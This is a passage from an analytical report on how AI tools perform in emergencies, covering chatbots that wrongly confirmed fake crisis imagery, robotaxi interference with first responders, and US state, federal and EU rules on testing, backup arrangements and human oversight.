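Reliable reports are scarce when an event begins, and the demand for quick answers competes with the need to check them, as Vision of Humanity notes about the Bondi attack. A chatbot may then treat true reports about the event as evidence that a particular image or video is real. For example, Grok judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv to be real, citing news coverage that was accurate about the strikes but did not confirm the video was genuine.

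Google Lens, an image search tool, made the same mistake after an attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025. Its AI overview described a fake image of an injured passenger as a still from a BBC report and linked to a real BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). The link made the answer look well supported, although readers could have checked the article for the image.

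False reports also end up in the material that chatbots search. *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a fact check from the European Broadcasting Union, lists the Crabtree story among the most widespread false claims about the shooting. Copies of a story can look like independent confirmation. Suppose each independent report triples the odds that a claim is true. Five such reports would multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵), but if four of them copied the first, the odds should only triple. A chatbot that counts matching pages without checking where they came from could assign very high odds to a fabricated story from a single source.

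Finally, chatbots often answer when they should wait. Developers train them to be helpful, and a user who asks whether a video is real usually wants a yes or no. However, DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies about a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Perhaps there was little related news for Grok to mistake for confirmation, whereas the airport video appeared amid many true reports of missile strikes. If so, chatbots are most likely to endorse a fake that closely fits a real event, such as a picture of a broken bridge after an earthquake.

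Corrections help, but they often arrive late or not at all. *Fact-check?* describes an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found little overlap between the posts that users asked about and those that received community notes. Most posts that users ask about would therefore lack the kind of correction that improved Grok's answers about the airport. When demand is high, X now lets only paying subscribers get replies from Grok, which could shut out other users during a major emergency.

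### Translating warnings and detecting fakes

The speed that makes chatbots risky can also help. Most of Grok's early replies about the airport video did not confirm it, and when the man who had posted it asked Grok about it, Grok contradicted him. A correct reply within seconds can reach a doubtful reader long before a professional fact-check does. *Asking Grok* cites research suggesting that people can find AI fact-checks persuasive even when they know AI wrote them, though this persuasiveness also makes wrong answers more harmful.

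AI is more reliable when it works from a warning that an official has already written. In 2023, the US National Weather Service began using AI to translate forecasts and warnings, which its staff had previously translated by hand. The service lost these translations for most of April 2025 because a contract had lapsed, so it still needed another way to reach people who did not read English. AI translations can also be too literal, as they were in the Andalusian call centre. But warnings reuse many phrases, such as "move to higher ground", so bilingual staff can check the translations of these phrases before a disaster.

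AI summaries could similarly help a control room handle hundreds of messages, provided that they keep the source of each report and count copies only once. Software for detecting fakes would also help engineers decide what to inspect first after a large earthquake, when they cannot visit every bridge at once. In the invented bridge example, a picture that the software labelled real would have a 28% chance of showing actual damage, about 260 times the chance for one it labelled fake. Engineers could use the labels to reach damaged bridges sooner, as long as trains stay off the others until someone has checked them.

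## Testing, backup arrangements and legal requirements

Each failure needs its own safeguard. An inspection protects a railway from being misled by a fake picture, but it doesn't help when a dispatcher dismisses a correct alert or a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Some safeguards are supported by much better evidence than others.

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does worse on real cases than its developer expected | Run it silently before staff see its output | Good: a check against real hospital stays exposed the Epic Sepsis Model's misses |
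| The tool is accurate but changes nothing | Show its output at random and compare results | Good: the Copenhagen trial |
| A high average hides errors on emergencies | Test many different severe cases | Good for finding faults, weak for estimating how common they are |
| Remote staff cannot keep up | Simulate a surge | Mostly arithmetic and the San Francisco blackout |
| One event disables the tool and its backup | Use backups with separate power, networks and suppliers | Strong reasoning, few measurements |
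| Staff cannot work without the tool | Hold unannounced drills with it switched off | Indirect, mainly from pilots |
| A false report triggers costly action | Get a second source | A few incidents, such as the Lancaster bridge |

### What each safeguard can and cannot find out

In silent running, a tool processes live cases but nobody sees its output, so its mistakes cannot hurt anyone. Staff later compare its answers with what happened. The main difficulty is collecting enough emergencies. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points, a service needs:

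0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 196 cardiac arrests

At Copenhagen's rate of one arrest in 152 calls, that takes about 30,000 calls. The Copenhagen software took almost three months to process that many, but a centre with 100 medical calls a day would need most of a year. Small centres could pool their results or replay old recordings of severe calls. The Copenhagen software was almost exactly as accurate on live calls as on recordings, so replays can be useful tests if the callers and the language are similar.

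Running an AI system silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, cannot show how staff will react to them. That takes a trial, and a trial that measures survival has to be very large. Suppose that 10% of cardiac arrest patients survive and an alert would raise this to 12%. A trial would need about 7,700 arrests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Copenhagen trial collected 654 in 16 months, so at that pace it would have taken more than 15 years. Unless many services join one trial, they will have to measure earlier outcomes instead, such as how soon the caller starts CPR. These are reasonable substitutes for survival when doctors already know that they affect it. The system's accuracy alone is a much poorer substitute.

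A load test of human support has to overload every channel that the same staff handle, all at once. A robotaxi company would need to simulate hundreds of requests from cars while testers call the emergency hotline. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. According to SFCTA, Waymo described better training for hotline staff and a new way of ranking problems by urgency at the March hearing, but would not say when it would have more capacity. A drill could show city officials how much capacity Waymo has without the company having to publish its staffing.

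Separate backups are hard to arrange because systems that seem separate can depend on the same infrastructure. Two AI tools from different vendors may run in the same data centre, and two mobile networks may share a mast or a power supply. An emergency service can ask its suppliers about shared infrastructure, but it is more reliable to switch off one component during an exercise and see what else stops.

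Some actions should be taken before a second source confirms the report. Network Rail rightly stopped its trains before anyone had inspected the bridge. A city deciding whether to evacuate a hospital has more reason to wait for confirmation, because moving very ill patients is dangerous and hard to undo. It can begin with easily reversed steps, such as calling in ambulances, while someone checks the report.

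### The US regulator's letter and what followed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). It had recorded cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

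That wording matters because a developer can put off an edge case until more common problems are solved. But the letter did not give the number of incidents NHTSA had recorded. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, that the letter names no company, sets no performance standard and is not a binding rule.

NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. Its 30 July announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, set out a package of measures but did not mention the meetings or any commitments from developers. The package included a request for public comment on new guidance covering emergency responders and remote assistance, and a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first national performance standards for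 driverless vehicles.

The same package allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. These vehicles have no steering wheel, and *Mid-Summer News*, a newsletter by Koopman and a colleague, raises the question of how emergency crews will move one that is in their way.

The newsletter also lists a Zoox software recall over driving into heavy smoke at a fire scene. A recall is a much stronger remedy than a letter, but it usually comes after a fault has appeared on the road, and it suits a software fault better than a shortage of remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey had asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance. Companies' standards for staff qualifications and connection delays vary widely, and Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque".

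A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July would turn some of the letter's demands into law. According to Fischer, it would require a hotline answered within 30 seconds, compliance within two minutes when officials close an area to driverless cars, and minimum performance standards within two years. Companies that broke these rules could face civil penalties.

### Texas

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas. An applicant must acknowledge that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans.

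The requirements in the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* include no time limit for answering a firefighter's call and no test of whether a plan works when many cars stop at once. The department can restrict or revoke an authorisation, but says it is unlikely to act unless a vehicle's behaviour could cause serious injury or death. It normally gives the company time to correct the problem first.

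According to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), police can still enforce traffic law, and the public has been able to file complaints since the start of June. A car that blocks an ambulance, as one did in Austin in March, could meet the injury threshold. But 50 cars that each block an ordinary street for a few minutes might not meet it individually, even if together they delay every ambulance in the district.

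### California

California's rules are far more specific. The text of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies to certify the following about their driverless cars since 1 July 2026:

- Staff who know the car's situation answer the emergency hotline within 30 seconds, at all hours when cars are on public roads.
- A first responder beside the car can reach such staff by voice within 30 seconds.
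- Remote staff can immobilise the car, move it as a responder directs, or let the responder move it.
- The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message.

Under the last duty, the company has two minutes to send the instruction, but the text sets no deadline for the cars to leave the closed area. California DMV's news release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that cars already inside must exit, but it gives no deadline either. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it revised its definition of a closed area after commenters objected that the draft went further than state law.

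The rules also require a redundant communications network for monitoring driverless cars, and a description of what happens if the link fails. This addresses the possibility that cars lost contact during the blackout. But the rules do not require the two networks to have separate power supplies, so one outage could still disable both.

### Whether a 30-second rule would have held in the blackout

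The hotline rule has no exception for disasters, so Waymo would have broken it on 20 December. The city's dispatchers averaged about five minutes on each of their 31 calls, mostly on hold.

A small staff could have met the rule that evening. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes. Suppose the calls came at random and each would have taken three minutes without the wait. Standard queueing formulas then give the following results for staff who only answer the hotline.

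| Dedicated hotline staff | Calls waiting more than 30 seconds |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | About 28% |
| 2 | About 3% |
| 3 | About 0.3% |

Cost is a weak excuse for a 53-minute call, because a small team that never handles requests from cars could have kept the line open. A company would need some extra staff, since real calls come in bunches and firefighters in the street ring the line too.

Answering the call promptly would not have been enough to free the ambulance. City staff were still asking for a crew 27 minutes after their first call. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stopped car, according to KQED. California requires companies to have staff who can get a car moved, but sets no deadline for doing it.

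An order to leave the area might have made the backlog worse, because hundreds of cars would have set off at once through dark junctions and some would have asked remote staff for permission to cross. Waymo's new ability to mark an area as blacked out should reduce those requests, so it is an important complement to the rule.

The rules had been in force for three days when dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). Waymo said that the batteries of several cars had died in the traffic, and tow trucks had to remove them (KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026)). Phil and Junko report that the company had tried to prepare by giving the city a contact on its team. A fast hotline cannot recharge dead batteries, so this failure does not show that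 Waymo broke the new rule, but it does show that a rule written in response to one failure can easily miss a different one.

Mayor Lurie drew a similar lesson that month in a letter to the state's transportation secretary, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" (KQED, 2026).

California already has a broader power that could help. Its motor vehicle department can limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or operation in bad weather, and can lift the limit once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The department could use this power to tie the size of a fleet to the support available in a disaster:

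Largest fleet = (number of staff × requests each person handles per minute) ÷ requests per car per minute

If ten people each handled one request a minute, and each car needed help every 20 minutes during a blackout, the company could support 200 cars. To run more, it would have to add staff or reduce how often its cars need help. Such a limit would work even when nobody had foreseen the cause of the requests, provided the drill used to measure the number of requests is realistic. The 50,000 miles of road testing that California requires at each stage before deployment are a poor guide to that number, because Waymo's whole fleet now drives that far in about two hours.

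### The EU AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers emergency tools more directly. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients. The Copenhagen software would probably count as high-risk, since it classifies calls. A tool that only translates what a caller says might not, because the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, even though a bad translation can also send help to the wrong place.

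Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their systems, keep records and make the systems suitably accurate and robust. Article 15 lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness and also covers poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

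These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Act also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make some older systems comply, so a call centre could use an existing tool for years before the duties apply to it.

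Naming a human overseer helps only if that person can notice a mistake and has time to act on it. Awareness of automation bias is not enough, since flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. An overseer who waits for a sepsis alert also has nothing to override when the system fails to raise one. The Act does require organisations to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, which is more useful than only requiring them to name someone.

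A better test of oversight would measure what the overseers do. A service could replay past calls with some wrong recommendations added and count how many of the wrong ones its staff reject, without putting any patient at risk. It could also count the correct recommendations they reject, since staff who override everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Article 14 does not specify such a test, but regulators could reasonably accept the results as evidence that oversight is effective.

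### Whether US medical device rules reach health chatbots

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing heart attacks would normally need the agency's authorisation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health without FDA review, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer to how a company promotes a product, but it has largely left general-purpose chatbots alone.

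A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for its advice. In 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that a professional facing a time-critical decision may be unable to review that basis, and cited automation bias as a concern. The agency relaxed that guidance in January 2026. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, so the law is formally stricter about software for patients.

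Whether an AI product is reviewed often depends on its stated purpose. A hospital tool sold to detect strokes goes through review, while a general chatbot that tells someone at home whether to call an ambulance may not, even though the person at home is less able to spot a bad answer. A disclaimer that the chatbot is not for diagnosis does not help a patient with worsening asthma recognize which advice to doubt.

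Requiring full device approval for every general chatbot would be hard to enforce, because people can ask almost any model about their symptoms. It could also take away good advice from people who cannot reach a doctor. A narrower rule would fit the evidence better. It could require companies that promote a chatbot for health questions to test it on a large set of independent emergency cases, publish its under-triage rate, and repeat the test after each major update.

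### Developers' objections

Developers object that some rules are expensive and don't improve safety. California's regulator accepted this in part. It stopped requiring companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, because routine and precautionary switches revealed little about safety. It now asks for reports of relevant system failures instead. It also dropped a proposal to make operators of heavy driverless vehicles list every route, after companies called it burdensome.

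Companies also complain that rules differ between states. AutoConnectedCar's *National AV Safety Forum* (2026) reports that at a national forum in March, the heads of Zoox and Waymo and a co-founder of the truck company Aurora agreed that the lack of a federal framework was the greatest obstacle to growth. The US transportation secretary has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. A single national standard would save companies effort, and it need not be weak. Mullin's bill uses the same 30-second and two-minute limits as California, so one hotline could serve both. Overriding California's rules before a national standard exists would leave first responders there with less protection than they have now.

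The most serious objection to extra testing is that people die because of the delay. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, every extra month means injuries that robotaxis could have prevented. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, has found that robotaxis have fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Phil and Junko call this encouraging, but note that there is far too little data to compare death rates.

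The harm from a delay depends on what a regulator delays. Suppose that human drivers have one serious crash every five million miles, that robotaxis have 88% fewer, and that without robotaxis people would drive the same distance themselves. Keeping Waymo's whole fleet, which drives four million miles a week, off the road for a year would then lead to about 37 more serious crashes. Parking its San Francisco cars for six hours during a blackout would lead to one more serious crash for about every 120 such evenings. The objection is therefore strong against a long general ban but very weak against suspending service when the traffic lights go out.

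For dispatch software and chatbots, the harm from waiting is less certain, because few trials have shown that these tools save lives. A service that expects a benefit can avoid much of the delay by introducing the tool on half its shifts, chosen at random. Half the callers then get any benefit immediately, and the service can compare them with the other half to decide whether to extend the tool to all shifts.
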